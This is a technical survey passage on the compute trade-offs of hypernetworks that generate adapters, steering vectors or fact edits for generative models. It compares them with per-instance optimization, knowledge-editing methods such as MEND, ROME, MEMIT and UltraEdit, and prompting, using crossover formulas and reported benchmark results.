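The training set had 15,000 faces, and fitting one DreamBooth model takes about 5 minutes, so fitting them all would take 1,250 GPU-hours before the hypernetwork's training could start. The 5-minute figure is for an ordinary DreamBooth model, and the compressed version may take a different amount of time. A network trained by regression can save compute only on new interventions, because each of its training targets has already been optimized separately. Unless those targets already exist for some other reason, the savings must first make up for the compute used to fit them.

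According to *HyperNet Fields* (Hedlin, Hayat and colleagues, 2025), early hypernetworks learned by backpropagation through the main network, but several later projects switched to precomputed weights despite this drawback because training was more stable.

### HyperNet Fields: matching the path

Hedlin and colleagues keep a regression loss but remove the need for fitted targets. Their hypernetwork H_φ(x, t) receives a photo x and a step number t, and outputs the weights that per-instance optimization would have reached after t steps. Each training step works as follows:

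1. Draw a photo x and a step t between 0 and T.
2. Compute the predicted weights θ̂_t = H_φ(x, t) and install them in the image generator.
3. Compute the change that one step of gradient descent would make, −η∇L(θ̂_t; x), where η is the step size.
4. Compute the change that the hypernetwork predicts, H_φ(x, t+1) − H_φ(x, t).
5. Update φ to reduce the squared difference between the two changes.

This works because of the starting point. The hypernetwork has the form

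H_φ(x, t) = θ₀ + (t/T) · H′_φ(x, t)

where H′ is the raw network output, so at t = 0 it always returns the same weights θ₀. If the start is right and every predicted step matches a gradient step, the weights at t = T are the ones that gradient descent would have reached. After training, the user asks for t = T directly and gets the adapter in one pass.

In the earlier example with loss (θ − c²)², gradient descent with c = 2 and a step size of 1/4 goes from 0 to 2, 3 and 3.5. If the hypernetwork outputs 3 at t = 2, the next gradient step adds 0.5, so the hypernetwork should output 3.5 at t = 3. Training never uses the final answer, 4. A real network matches each step only approximately, and the errors can build up along the path, which had 500 steps in the face experiments.

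Hedlin and colleagues trained their network for 1.5 days on eight A100 GPUs, or 12 GPU-days, and put the preparation of HyperDreamBooth's targets at 50 GPU-days. But the 50 GPU-days are for an RTX 3090, a slower chip, so the saving in computation is probably well below fourfold. On the other hand, Hedlin and colleagues used twice as many photos, and the 50 GPU-days don't include training HyperDreamBooth's hypernetwork. Their method can also flip photos or alter their colours during training, whereas ordinary regression would need a newly fitted adapter for each altered photo.

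The results on human faces were mixed:

| Method | Face recognition | Image similarity (DINO) | Match to prompt (CLIP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DreamBooth | 0.618 | 0.441 | 0.282 |
| HyperDreamBooth | 0.655 | 0.473 | 0.286 |
| HyperNet Fields | 0.325 | 0.605 | 0.268 |

Hedlin and colleagues call this performance comparable, but the face-recognition score is only half of HyperDreamBooth's. The short tuning step that HyperDreamBooth runs after the prediction can't explain the gap, because its hypernetwork alone scored 0.631. The generated images are very similar to the input photo but match the prompt less well, which suggests that they copy more of the photo's general appearance and less of what identifies the person. On animal faces, which had no recognition test, the method beat DreamBooth on both image similarity and prompt match.

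### Direct comparisons

Experiments that change only the training signal are rare. Sun and colleagues ran one on the version of HyperSteer that receives only the steering prompt. For regression, they used the ReFT-r1 vectors from AxBench as targets, with the loss

1 − cos(v, v\*) + ‖v − v\*‖²

where v is the generated vector and v\* the fitted one. Charakorn and colleagues trained Text-to-LoRA both to reproduce existing adapters and to make the adapted model give correct answers. For Doc-to-LoRA, they compared two end-to-end losses. The scores below use different scales, so only the comparisons within each system are meaningful:

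| System | Training signal | Held-in | Held-out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HyperSteer | fitted vectors | 0.511 | 0.375 |
| HyperSteer | language-modelling loss | 0.517 | 0.340 |
| Text-to-LoRA | fitted adapters | – | 61.8 |
| Text-to-LoRA | correct answers | – | 66.3 |
| Doc-to-LoRA | next token only | – | 0.763 |
| Doc-to-LoRA | full distribution | – | 0.819 |

For HyperSteer the two signals are effectively tied. The test covered only ten concepts after one pass over the training data, so a difference of 0.035 could easily be noise. A tie is also plausible because a steering vector has no factors, so two different lists of numbers can't represent the same vector. The fitted vectors were also about as good as those this version of HyperSteer learned without them, since it matches but doesn't beat ReFT-r1 on held-in concepts. Better targets, such as the RePS vectors, might have given regression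 an advantage.

Regression wouldn't have been practical for the cross-attention version, because Sun and colleagues would have had to fit a separate vector for each of over a million combinations of concept and user prompt.

The gap is clearer for Text-to-LoRA, whose figures come from The Decoder. Putting the task description in the prompt scored 60.6, and the network trained on fitted adapters did barely better. Yet in a test with nine fitted adapters for tasks from the training set, Charakorn and colleagues found that the reproduced versions performed as well as the originals. A network can memorize arbitrary factors for a small number of known tasks, but that doesn't help it with a new one. According to The Decoder, the researchers attribute the advantage of end-to-end training to better grouping of similar tasks. This fits the finding by Huang and colleagues that similar tasks need not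 have similar factors. When Huang and colleagues reproduced Text-to-LoRA, training on fitted adapters gave 35.2% on unseen tasks, half a point above the model with no adapter.

The Doc-to-LoRA comparison concerns how much information each training example provides. With next-token prediction, the student model learns only from the one token that the teacher wrote at each position. The full-distribution loss is the usual context-distillation loss, which also uses the probabilities the teacher gave to the other likely tokens. (To save storage, Charakorn and colleagues kept only the top 16 at each position.) For tokens drawn at random from the teacher's distribution, the two losses are closely related:

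average next-token loss = KL(teacher ‖ student) + entropy of the teacher

The entropy doesn't depend on the student, so with unlimited data the same hypernetwork would minimise both losses. Using the full distribution mainly makes the training signal less noisy. If the teacher splits its probability between "car" and "vehicle", one example gives the student both probabilities, while next-token prediction needs many examples to convey the split.

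The advantage was larger in a more unusual test, where the adapter stored the question and the passage stayed in the prompt. Recall was 0.385 with the full distribution and 0.235 with next-token prediction. But both networks were only half trained, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

End-to-end losses also allow training on plain text. In its first training stage, *SHINE* turns a passage into an adapter, and the adapted model must write out the passage from memory. The paper calls this task "reconstruction", but the loss compares words, not weights. In a second task, the hypernetwork sees only part of the passage and the model must still produce all of it, which discourages overfitting. Overfitting can also be a problem in image generation. In *Finetuning-Free Personalization of Text to Image Generation via Hypernetworks* (2025), a hypernetwork trained without regularization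 followed prompts such as "a person wearing a santa hat" poorly.

### Backpropagation through a large model

End-to-end training takes a lot of compute and memory when the main model is large. The forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and sending the error signal back takes about two more. Ordinary training needs another two to update the weights, but the main model's weights are frozen here. Doc-to-LoRA's training data contain 7.3 billion tokens of questions and answers. One pass over them takes about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations with Gemma-2-2B, which has 2.6 billion parameters, and about 2 × 10²¹ with a 70-billion-parameter model. The larger model's weights alone fill 140 GB at 16 bits per number, and the GPUs must also store activations for the backward pass.

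The position of the intervention also matters, because the error signal only has to travel back to the earliest layer the intervention changes. For a vector at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, the signal passes through only the last few of the model's 26 layers. For adapters in every layer, it passes through the whole model.

HyperNet Fields still computes a gradient through the main model at every training step. Ordinary regression doesn't need these gradients while the hypernetwork trains, but fitting the targets usually involves backpropagation too. Researchers can then reuse the fitted targets to try many hypernetwork designs without running the main model again. Targets such as differences of means need no backpropagation, but they steer poorly.

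With end-to-end training, every new design or loss requires another full training run through the main model. This is a constraint even with small models. With Gemma-2-2B, Charakorn and colleagues compared their two losses on half-trained networks because full training required too much compute.

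## Changing single facts: learned editors and direct solutions

Correcting a single fact directly takes only seconds, so a trained network can save little time per fact. Researchers have still developed both approaches in parallel since the early 2020s, and the two have competed longer in fact editing than in any other area.

An edit changes the weights so that the model gives a new answer to one question, such as "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" (Storing a whole document takes a larger intervention, such as the adapters described earlier.) Researchers usually report three scores: success on the edited questions, success on rephrasings of them, and accuracy on unrelated questions.

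### MEND and MALMEN: learning to improve a gradient

Fine-tuning a model on a single corrected answer to edit a fact tends to cause overfitting. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) instead trained a network, MEND, to turn the fine-tuning gradient into a better update.

The gradient for one large matrix has millions of entries, but it has a simple structure. Let u be the layer's input for one token, and let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient with respect to W is then δuᵀ, so for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, two vectors of 4,096 numbers determine all 16.8 million entries. MEND's editor takes in these two vectors and outputs two new ones:

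(u, δ) → (ũ, δ̃), then W ← W − α δ̃ũᵀ

where α is a learned step size. A linear network that took in the whole gradient matrix and output two such vectors would need 2 × 4,096³ ≈ 137 billion parameters.

Before training, the editor returns its input unchanged, so it starts from the ordinary, normalized gradient. In a text-generation test on a small model, starting from random weights instead lowered edit success from 0.86 to 0.27, and removing the normalization lowered it to 0.02.

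Training is end-to-end. Each step edits the frozen model with one fact and minimizes

−0.1 · log p_edited(y′ | x′) + KL( p_original(· | x_loc) ‖ p_edited(· | x_loc) )

where x′ is a rephrased question, y′ its new answer and x_loc an unrelated input. This takes less than a day on one GPU, even for models with over 10 billion parameters. On GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, MEND reached an edit success of 0.88, compared with 0.80 for fine-tuning, and did less damage to unrelated text.

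MEND did worse when editing several facts at once, because it adds up their updates. Its success fell from 0.98 for one fact to 0.67 for 125 facts.

For example, suppose a layer has one output, and two facts have the inputs, or keys, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). The first edit should raise the output for its key by 1, and the second should lower the output for its key by 1. The updates (1, 0) and (−0.8, −0.6) each work alone. Their sum is (0.2, −0.6), which changes the output by only 0.2 for the first key and −0.2 for the second.

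Tan, Zhang and Fu (2023), in *Massive Editing for Large Language Model via Meta Learning*, kept MEND's editor but changed how the updates are combined. Their method, MALMEN, first computes the change d_j that each separate update would make to the output for its own key u_j. It then finds a single update S that comes close to making all these changes:

min_S ‖SU − D‖² + λ‖S‖², with solution S = DUᵀ(UUᵀ + λI)⁻¹

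The columns of U are the keys, and those of D are the changes. In the example, the solution for λ near zero is (1, −3), which makes both changes exactly. This update is much larger than the sum, and the λ term limits its size. With 512 simultaneous edits to GPT-2, MALMEN succeeded on 99.7% of the facts, compared with 52.2% when Tan and colleagues added up the updates.

### ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit: solving for the update

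Direct methods need no trained editor. ROME (rank-one model editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes the second feed-forward matrix, W, in one layer. To edit "The president of the United States is", it uses the input to W at the subject's last token, "States", as the key k. Gradient descent then finds an output vector v\* that makes the new answer likely. The weight update has a formula, so only v\* needs iterative optimization.

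Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, state the underlying problem. Let the columns of K₀ be keys from ordinary text, whose outputs should stay the same. The update Δ should satisfy (W + Δ)k = v\* and keep ‖ΔK₀‖² as small as possible. The solution is

Δ = (v\* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k), where C = K₀K₀ᵀ

Multiplying Δ by k gives exactly v\* − Wk, the change needed to store the fact. The factor C⁻¹ weights the update away from directions in which ordinary keys have large components.

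Suppose the preserved keys are (10, 0) and (0, 1), so C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, and the output for k = (1, 1) should rise by 1. The smallest update that does this is (0.5, 0.5), but it changes the output for (10, 0) by 5. ROME's formula gives about (0.01, 0.99), which changes that output by only 0.1.

For many facts, MEMIT replaces the exact constraint with a compromise between new and preserved outputs:

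Δ = RKᵀ(KKᵀ + λC)⁻¹

where K contains the new keys and R the required changes, v\* − Wk for each fact. It also spreads the changes over several layers. This is MALMEN's formula with two differences: C replaces the identity matrix, and the required changes come from a separate optimization for each fact instead of a trained network.

AlphaEdit restricts the update to directions in which the preserved keys have no component, so the outputs for those keys do not change at all. If (10, 0) were the only preserved key in the example, the update would be (0, 1). When edits arrive over time, AlphaEdit also penalizes changes to the outputs for previously edited keys.

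In early comparisons, learned editors were faster. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced MEMIT, reports that MEND made 10,000 edits to GPT-J in 98 seconds, while ROME took 12.3 hours. The 98 seconds exclude training, and a third of MEND's edits already failed at 125 facts, so this speed has little practical value. Tan and colleagues compared MALMEN with MEMIT more fairly, using 16,384 facts and including training time. MALMEN took 12.25 hours, compared with 33.75 for MEMIT, and edited more successfully.

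### Editing a model that has already changed

The MALMEN comparison applied all the facts at once. In practice, corrections arrive over time, and each one has to work on a model that earlier edits have changed.

MEND and MALMEN learn to handle new facts but not changes to the model, because they train only on the unedited model. Each edit changes the activations and gradients that the next edit depends on, so the editor's inputs gradually move away from its training data. *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) puts the limit for such editors at around 100 sequential edits.

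Their method, RLEdit, trains the editor on whole sequences:

1. Apply an edit to the current model and keep the changed weights.
2. Measure the loss on this fact and on the last few facts, with less weight on older ones. Add a penalty for changes on unrelated inputs and another for large updates.
3. Continue to the end of the sequence, add up the losses, and update the editor.

Li and colleagues describe this as reinforcement learning, with the negative loss as the reward. The editor's training now includes models at many stages of editing.

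They tested it on 8,000 facts from ZsRE, a question-answering dataset, in batches of 20. These are the results in percent for Llama-3-8B. The times include training the editor or computing C:

| Method | Success | Rephrased | Unrelated | Seconds per fact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROME | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| MEMIT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 6.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 86.8 | 81.5 | 29.1 | 6.2 |
| MEND | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
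| MALMEN | 9.9 | 9.0 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| MALMEN, retrained for each new edit | 12.2 | 11.1 | 2.4 | 9.4 |
| RLEdit | 89.4 | 87.3 | 44.8 | 0.2 |

RLEdit took about 30 minutes to edit all 8,000 facts, while AlphaEdit took almost 14 hours. Retraining MALMEN during the edits quadrupled its time and barely helped. But at 9.4 seconds per fact, the retraining must have been brief, so longer retraining might still work.

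The ranking also depends on the model and the data. On Mistral-7B, AlphaEdit scored 0 and RLEdit 71.1. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, MALMEN, which was trained without sequence-level training, succeeded on 94.6% of the edits to Gemma-2-9B, almost as many as RLEdit (95.4%). FEVER has only a few possible answers, which may make its edits easier to preserve.

*HiEdit* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds to RLEdit a second network that selects which layers to change for each fact. This improved performance by 8.48% on average while changing only half of the layers per edit.

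### Why direct methods fail too

ROME and MEMIT scored close to zero in the same test, although they have no trained network that could become outdated. They did poorly because each new update can undo earlier ones.

The two keys are again (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), both outputs start at 0, and C is the identity matrix. The first edit adds (1, 0), which sets the first output to 1 but also raises the second to 0.8. The second edit then has to lower the second output by 1.8 to reach −1. It adds (−1.44, −1.08), which also lowers the first output to −0.44. The first fact is lost, even though the joint solution (1, −3) satisfies both.

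Corrections of this kind also make the weights grow. Liu and colleagues derived worst-case limits on this growth after t edits. For methods that ignore earlier edits, the limit rises in proportion to t. For methods that penalize changes to previously edited outputs, such as AlphaEdit, it rises like log t. If every update instead gives the joint solution for all the facts so far, the limit stays constant.

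Computing the joint solution doesn't require storing all the facts. Liu and colleagues keep two running sums for each layer:

A_t = A_{t−1} + k_t k_tᵀ, B_t = B_{t−1} + r_t k_tᵀ, W_t = W₀ + B_t A_t⁻¹

Here W₀ is the original matrix, A₀ = λC, B₀ = 0, and r_t is the required change measured on the original model. For a single layer, W_t is exactly the matrix MEMIT would produce from all t facts at once.

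They tested this version of MEMIT on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with one fact per update. On ZsRE, its success rate was 97.4% after 300 facts and 97.7% after 6,000. RLEdit's success rate fell from 93.8% to 0% over the same range, and MEND had failed by 300 facts.

The number of weight updates explains RLEdit's collapse better than the number of facts does. Its good results with 8,000 facts took only 400 updates, because the facts came in batches of 20. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraEdit*, measured 91.3% for RLEdit after 20,000 facts, in just 200 updates of 100 facts each. AlphaEdit fits this pattern too, since it worked for 400 updates in Li and colleagues' test on Llama-3-8B but failed after about 2,000 single edits in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Sequence-level training lets an editor handle more updates, but evidently not an unlimited number.

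### UltraEdit: a learned editor without the learning

Gu and colleagues went on to remove the trained network altogether. For each fact, their method takes the same two vectors as MEND, the layer's input h and the gradient δ at its output. It normalizes every entry with a running mean and standard deviation over all edits so far, which gives h̃ and δ̃. The required change for each fact is then

v = −η‖h̃‖² δ̃

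where η is a fixed step size, and regularized least squares combines these changes into one update. This is close to MALMEN with the editor network replaced by normalization.

After 20,000 ZsRE facts were edited in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, UltraEdit succeeded on 90.1% of them and RLEdit on 91.3%. UltraEdit did better on Mistral-7B (85.3% to 72.6%) and worse on Qwen2.5-7B (82.0% to 84.7%), so RLEdit's trained network had no consistent advantage. Gu and colleagues also report that UltraEdit is over seven times faster than the previous best method and uses less than a quarter of the memory. UltraEdit needs no training examples, whereas they trained RLEdit on as many facts as it later had to edit. On a larger dataset that they built, UltraEdit succeeded on 83.5% of 2 million facts.

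The running averages are essential. Mean success across three models was 84.5% with them, 36.2% without any normalization, and 1.1% when Gu and colleagues stopped updating the averages during editing. The last result supports the explanation that MEND and MALMEN fail because statistics from an earlier state of the model become misleading. But the frozen averages also came from fewer facts, which may account for part of the drop.

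These tests used 100 facts per update, so they don't show whether UltraEdit would survive thousands of single-fact updates.

### Stricter tests

The usual success score checks whether the model's most likely prediction matches the new answer. Gu and colleagues also had a language model judge free responses, rejecting any that contradicted the correct answer or repeated it. The success rates on ZsRE were much lower:

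| Method | Llama-3-8B, usual | Llama-3-8B, judged | Mistral-7B, usual | Mistral-7B, judged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaEdit | 74.3 | 58.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RLEdit | 91.3 | 47.1 | 72.6 | 7.8 |
| UltraEdit | 90.1 | 52.9 | 85.3 | 24.5 |

On Llama-3-8B the order reverses and AlphaEdit comes first, so a lead of a few points on the usual score is weak evidence that one editor is better than another.

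Accuracy on unrelated questions can mislead in the other direction. The Llama model scored 38.9% on ZsRE's unrelated questions before editing and 49.5% after UltraEdit's 20,000 edits. Editing thousands of similar questions probably taught it the expected form of answer. Tests of general ability are more informative. UltraEdit left scores on four such tests almost unchanged or higher, while AlphaEdit lowered all four and RLEdit clearly lowered one, a test of logical inference.

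Both approaches also have trouble with the consequences of a fact. In WikiBigEdit, a dataset of real changes to Wikidata, some questions require combining an edited fact with others. Llama-3-8B answered 26.4% of these correctly before editing. After 17,000 edits, it answered 35.6% correctly with UltraEdit, 28.1% with RLEdit and almost none with AlphaEdit. With UltraEdit, it answered 79.6% of direct questions about the edited facts correctly.

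An edit can also change facts it should leave alone. When Mitchell and colleagues used MEND to correct the name of Mexico's president, the model gave the same name for the vice president. Edits made with MALMEN, however, don't reliably generalize from "What is the capital of France?" to "Of what country is Paris the capital?"

A learned editor can at least train on such cases, since its loss can include any question whose answer should change. *PropMEND* (2025) identifies the structure of MEND's losses as a major limitation and modifies them so that edits carry over to related knowledge. ROME's formula has no comparable term for an edit's consequences, since it fixes the output for one key and changes the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

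## How many targets make the trained network cheaper

RLEdit trained its editor and changed 8,000 facts in half an hour. Most networks that generate vectors or adapters take far longer to train, some of them weeks on dozens of GPUs, so they save compute only when there are many targets.

### The crossover formula

Let D be the compute for preparing the training data and T the compute for training the hypernetwork. Let c_opt be the compute for optimizing one intervention and c_gen the compute for generating one. For N targets, the totals are

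per-instance optimization: N · c_opt

hypernetwork: D + T + N · c_gen

The compute crossover is the N at which they are equal:

N\* = (D + T) / (c_opt − c_gen)

Generating an intervention usually takes less than a second, so c_gen hardly matters. N\* is then roughly the number of targets that the same GPUs could have optimized in the time they spent preparing the data and training the network. If preparation and training take 100 GPU-hours and one optimization takes half a GPU-hour, the crossover is 200 targets.

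N is the number of interventions that someone needs. A training target that nobody uses adds to the training compute but not to N. Each new version of a target counts again, so a document that changes every week counts as 52 targets a year.

Training the network by regression raises the crossover, because D then includes fitting the training targets, such as HyperDreamBooth's 15,000 faces at about 5 minutes each. Maiorca and colleagues note that each new face also needs about 20 seconds of fine-tuning, so the network saves about 280 of the 300 seconds per face. Even without counting the time to train the hypernetwork, the crossover is 15,000 × 300 / 280 ≈ 16,000 faces.

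### HyperTransport: about 233 concepts

HyperTransport trained for 8 hours on 8 GPUs, or 64 GPU-hours. Fitting LinEAS to the same 618 concepts takes about 170 GPU-hours, or 0.275 per concept, so

N\* = 64 / 0.275 ≈ 233 concepts

Generating the data hardly changes the crossover. A language model writes the descriptions in at most 2 seconds per concept, which adds about 20 minutes for all 618. The crossover is similar, at 246 concepts, if we use the separately reported LinEAS time of 936 seconds per concept.

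The choice of per-target method matters more. On the smaller generator, Nitro-1-PixArt, Linear-AcT scored almost the same as HyperTransport on both concept and input fidelity, and took 167 seconds per concept instead of LinEAS's 543. If HyperTransport also needed 64 GPU-hours on Nitro, its crossover against Linear-AcT would be about 1,400 concepts. (It probably needed less, since LinEAS also runs faster on Nitro.)

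The calculation assumes that training takes 64 GPU-hours however many concepts the user needs. This is reasonable if the network has to handle arbitrary new concepts, because it then needs a broad training set even if users request only a few. But someone with a fixed list of 100 concepts could train on just those. HyperTransport made 300 passes over its training concepts, at about 1.2 GPU-seconds per concept per pass. At that rate, training on 100 concepts would take about 10 GPU-hours, compared with 27.5 for LinEAS. If 300 passes over only the needed concepts are always enough, the hypernetwork takes less compute than LinEAS for any number of concepts.

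However, 300 passes probably wouldn't be enough. With 100 concepts, the network would get less than a sixth as many updates in total, and HyperSteer's results, below, suggest that a network trained on few concepts needs more compute per concept.

The 64 GPU-hours also cover only one training run. Maiorca and colleagues compared nine text and image encoders, and trained a separate hypernetwork for each with the same 300 passes. If each of these runs took as many GPU-hours as the main one, counting them would raise the crossover tenfold, to about 2,300 concepts. Teams have to repeat this search only if they develop a new design rather than adopt the finished one.

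### HyperSteer: about 284 concepts

Sun and colleagues measured how HyperSteer's training cost changes with the number of concepts. They counted TFLOPs, or trillions of arithmetic operations. Training one ReFT-r1 vector took about 666. They then trained the cross-attention version of HyperSteer on sets of 10 to 16,000 concepts. Each run stopped when the loss on ten test concepts matched the average loss that ReFT-r1 achieved on them. To the resulting cost per concept, they fitted the curve

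f(c) = 87.7 + 1521.15 · exp(−0.0034c)

where c is the number of concepts. Training cost isn't fixed here, so the crossover is the point where the cost per concept equals that of ReFT-r1:

87.7 + 1521.15 · exp(−0.0034c) = 666.27

exp(−0.0034c) = 578.57 / 1521.15 ≈ 0.380

c = −ln(0.380) / 0.0034 ≈ 284

The uncertainty that Sun and colleagues give for ReFT-r1's cost, about 21 TFLOPs either way, moves the crossover between 274 and 295. The fitted curve implies these costs:

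| Concepts | HyperSteer, TFLOPs per concept | HyperSteer, total | ReFT-r1, total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1,558 | 15,600 | 6,700 |
| 100 | 1,170 | 117,000 | 66,600 |
| 284 | 667 | 189,000 | 189,000 |
| 350 | 550 | 193,000 | 233,000 |
| 1,155 | 118 | 136,000 | 770,000 |
| 16,000 | 88 | 1.4 million | 10.7 million |

At 16,000 concepts, HyperSteer needs less than a seventh of the compute that separate vectors need. On a GPU that sustains 100 TFLOPs per second, it would take about 4 hours to train HyperSteer and 30 hours to train the separate vectors. The choice matters little at the crossover, where either method would take about half an hour on the same GPU.

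Oddly, on the fitted curve, the total compute for training decreases as the number of concepts rises from 350 to 1,155. More varied data might help the network reach the target loss in fewer steps, but the decrease could also be an artefact of fitting an exponential to a limited number of runs. The curve fits these measurements closely (R² = 0.998) but has no theoretical basis, so it's a poor guide to other models or networks.

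The ten test concepts were also part of every training set, and only the user prompts were new. The analysis therefore measures how much compute HyperSteer needs to learn concepts it trains on. It doesn't show how much training the network needs before it works on unseen concepts, which is what most users would want it for. The analysis also compares losses instead of steering scores. For their main results, Sun and colleagues trained for three passes over the data, which may have taken more compute than reaching the target loss did.

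### Doc-to-LoRA: at least 5,500 documents

Doc-to-LoRA's main training run took about 5 days on 8 H200 GPUs, or 960 GPU-hours. Context distillation with 100 generated questions takes 631 seconds per passage on one H200, including the time to generate the questions, while Doc-to-LoRA takes about 0.09 seconds. Leaving out data generation, the crossover is

N\* = 960 × 3,600 / 631 ≈ 5,500 documents

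Generating the training data was also a large job. A 12-billion-parameter model wrote questions about most of about 3.2 million passages, and Gemma-2-2B answered them. Charakorn and colleagues haven't published the GPU-hours for this step. Every 1,000 GPU-hours adds about 5,700 documents to the crossover, so if generating the data took as many GPU-hours as training, the crossover would be about 11,000 documents.

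It also depends on how thorough the distillation is:

| Questions per document | Seconds per document | Crossover without data generation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 129 | 26,800 |
| 50 | 312 | 11,100 |
| 100 | 631 | 5,500 |

Even with 100 questions, distillation scored well below Doc-to-LoRA on these passages. Charakorn and colleagues expect distillation to overtake the hypernetwork with hundreds or thousands of questions. Each question adds a little over 6 seconds, so distillation with 1,000 questions would take about 6,300 seconds per document and lower the crossover to around 550 documents. A crossover of 5,500 documents may therefore be too high if the goal is equal quality. But these times are for processing one document at a time. Someone with thousands of documents could generate questions for many of them in parallel, which uses a GPU more efficiently and would raise the crossover.

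Halfway through training, Doc-to-LoRA's relative score on SQuAD was 0.819, about the same as its final 0.814. Stopping there would halve the training compute and lower the crossover to about 2,700 documents. But the second half of training improved the network on less familiar tasks. In the test where the adapter stored the question instead of the passage, recall rose from 0.385 to 0.587.

A narrower range of targets takes much less training. Charakorn and colleagues also trained a hypernetwork whose adapters only had to store a four-digit number hidden in a long text, which took about 3 hours on a single H200 GPU.

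More ambitious networks take far more compute to train. CLIK took 39,100 GPU-hours, so at 631 seconds of distillation per document, its crossover is about 223,000 documents. The crossover is about 59,000 for CLIK-B and 74,000 for the version of Doc-to-LoRA that Zhong and colleagues retrained on three times as many passages as the original. All three figures are rough, because distillation would probably take longer on Qwen3-4B than on the smaller Gemma-2-2B, which would lower them.

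### The cost of each use

The formula so far covers only the cost of producing interventions. Suppose the model uses each one M times, and each use costs u_opt with an optimized intervention and u_gen with the hypernetwork. Then

N\* = (D + T) / [c_opt − c_gen − M(u_gen − u_opt)]

For stored interventions of equal size, such as those from HyperTransport and LinEAS, u_gen = u_opt and M has no effect.

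For a network that runs again on every prompt, u_gen is larger, and each use eats into the savings. Beyond a certain M the denominator is negative, and no number of targets makes the hypernetwork cheaper. If a steering prompt has 20 tokens, each run of HyperSteer with cross-attention, with its 2.6 billion parameters, takes

2 × 2.6 billion × 20 ≈ 0.1 TFLOPs

With 16,000 concepts, HyperSteer needs about 579 fewer TFLOPs of training per concept than ReFT-r1. It loses this advantage after about 5,600 prompts per concept.

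The limit can be much lower when measured in GPU time, because such a short pass leaves most of the GPU's arithmetic capacity idle. Jin and colleagues found that HyperSteer took 88 milliseconds longer per prompt than a stored vector. At 100 TFLOPs per second, 579 TFLOPs take 5.8 seconds, the same as the extra time for about 65 prompts. A busy server that handles many prompts at once would come closer to the higher limit.

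FLAS adds about 2.2 seconds to a 128-token response, so about 270 such responses use as much extra GPU time as a ten-minute optimization. Input-dependent networks therefore save the most GPU time when there are many concepts and each is used only a few times.

### Comparison with prompting

Prompting needs no training, but the model has to process the extra text with every query. For Gemma-2-2B, reading a 50-token steering instruction takes about 0.26 TFLOPs. Training a ReFT-r1 vector takes as much compute as reading the instruction 2,600 times. Training HyperSteer on 16,000 concepts takes 88 TFLOPs per concept. Including the compute HyperSteer uses on every query, its total falls below that of prompting after about 560 queries per concept.

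A server can also store the keys and values it computed for the instruction (the KV cache) and reuse them for later queries. The model then processes the instruction only once, and the remaining extra computation comes from new tokens attending to it. Zhengxuan Wu (2025), in *On representation steering*, argues that this makes the efficiency advantage of steering vectors very small in practice. The instruction's share of memory and compute shrinks as the conversation gets longer. In a context of 4,096 tokens, a 100-token instruction takes up 2.4% of the cache. Wu concludes that research on steering should always include prompting as a baseline and shouldn't assume that vectors are more efficient.

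Prompting adds even less compute for image styles, where the style's name is enough. Saving a few words per image can't make up for HyperTransport's 64 GPU-hours, so HyperTransport is preferable to prompting only if it gives better results.

Documents are a better opportunity, because they are much longer than steering instructions. Zhong and colleagues measured the costs for 2,048-token documents with Qwen3-4B. The speed in the last column is for 32 requests at once, each about a different document:

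| Method | Once per document (ms) | Delay before each answer (ms) | Stored per document (MiB) | Tokens generated per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Document in the prompt | – | 185.2 | – | 5,200 |
| Document in the prompt, cached | 182.1 | 3.7 | 288 | 5,200 |
| CLIK | 427.0 | 3.5 | 40.5 | 8,300 |
| CLIK-B | 204.4 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 8,900 |

Excluding training, CLIK takes less time than uncached prompting from the third question about a document. CLIK's delay before each answer is almost the same as with cached prompting, but it generates text faster because the model doesn't have to attend to the document. For a 32-token answer, this saves about 2.3 milliseconds of GPU time, or 2.5 including the slightly shorter delay. CLIK therefore needs about 100 questions per document to make up for its slower first step.

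CLIK saves 184 milliseconds per question compared with uncached prompting and 2.5 milliseconds compared with cached prompting. Because training took 39,100 GPU-hours, CLIK would have to answer about 765 million questions to break even with uncached prompting and about 56 billion to break even with cached prompting. Longer documents and longer answers would reduce these numbers, but probably not enough for most users, who would also have to accept less accurate answers. Even a hypernetwork that uses much less compute than context distillation can use far more than prompting.

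Memory is a stronger argument for adapters. For 5,000 documents, the caches would take up about 1.4 TB, CLIK's adapters about 200 GB, and CLIK-B's about 14 GB. With 32 requests at once, peak memory was 19.2 GB for prompting and 13.6 GB for CLIK, including the hypernetwork. For documents under 288 tokens, however, the cache is smaller than CLIK's adapter.

Compressing the prompt also saves memory and time. Zhong and colleagues tested LLMLingua-2, which shortens the text to a quarter of its length by deleting less important words. With it, the delay before each answer was 46 milliseconds, and the average F1 score was 32.9, slightly above CLIK's 30.0. A user can apply this existing compressor without training a hypernetwork.

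An adapter also loses much of its advantage when the text keeps changing. In one test, Zhong and colleagues regenerated CLIK's adapter after every turn of a conversation to include the latest question and answer. By the fifth turn, a reply took 564 milliseconds, compared with 109 when the adapter stayed the same.

### Waiting time

A hypernetwork can be worthwhile because it shortens the wait for each target, even when there are far too few targets for it to reduce total compute. HyperTransport shortens the wait by over 15 minutes per style compared with LinEAS, and the saving is the same for the first concept as for the thousandth.

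For N targets below the crossover, the price of avoiding the wait is

(D + T)/N − (c_opt − c_gen)

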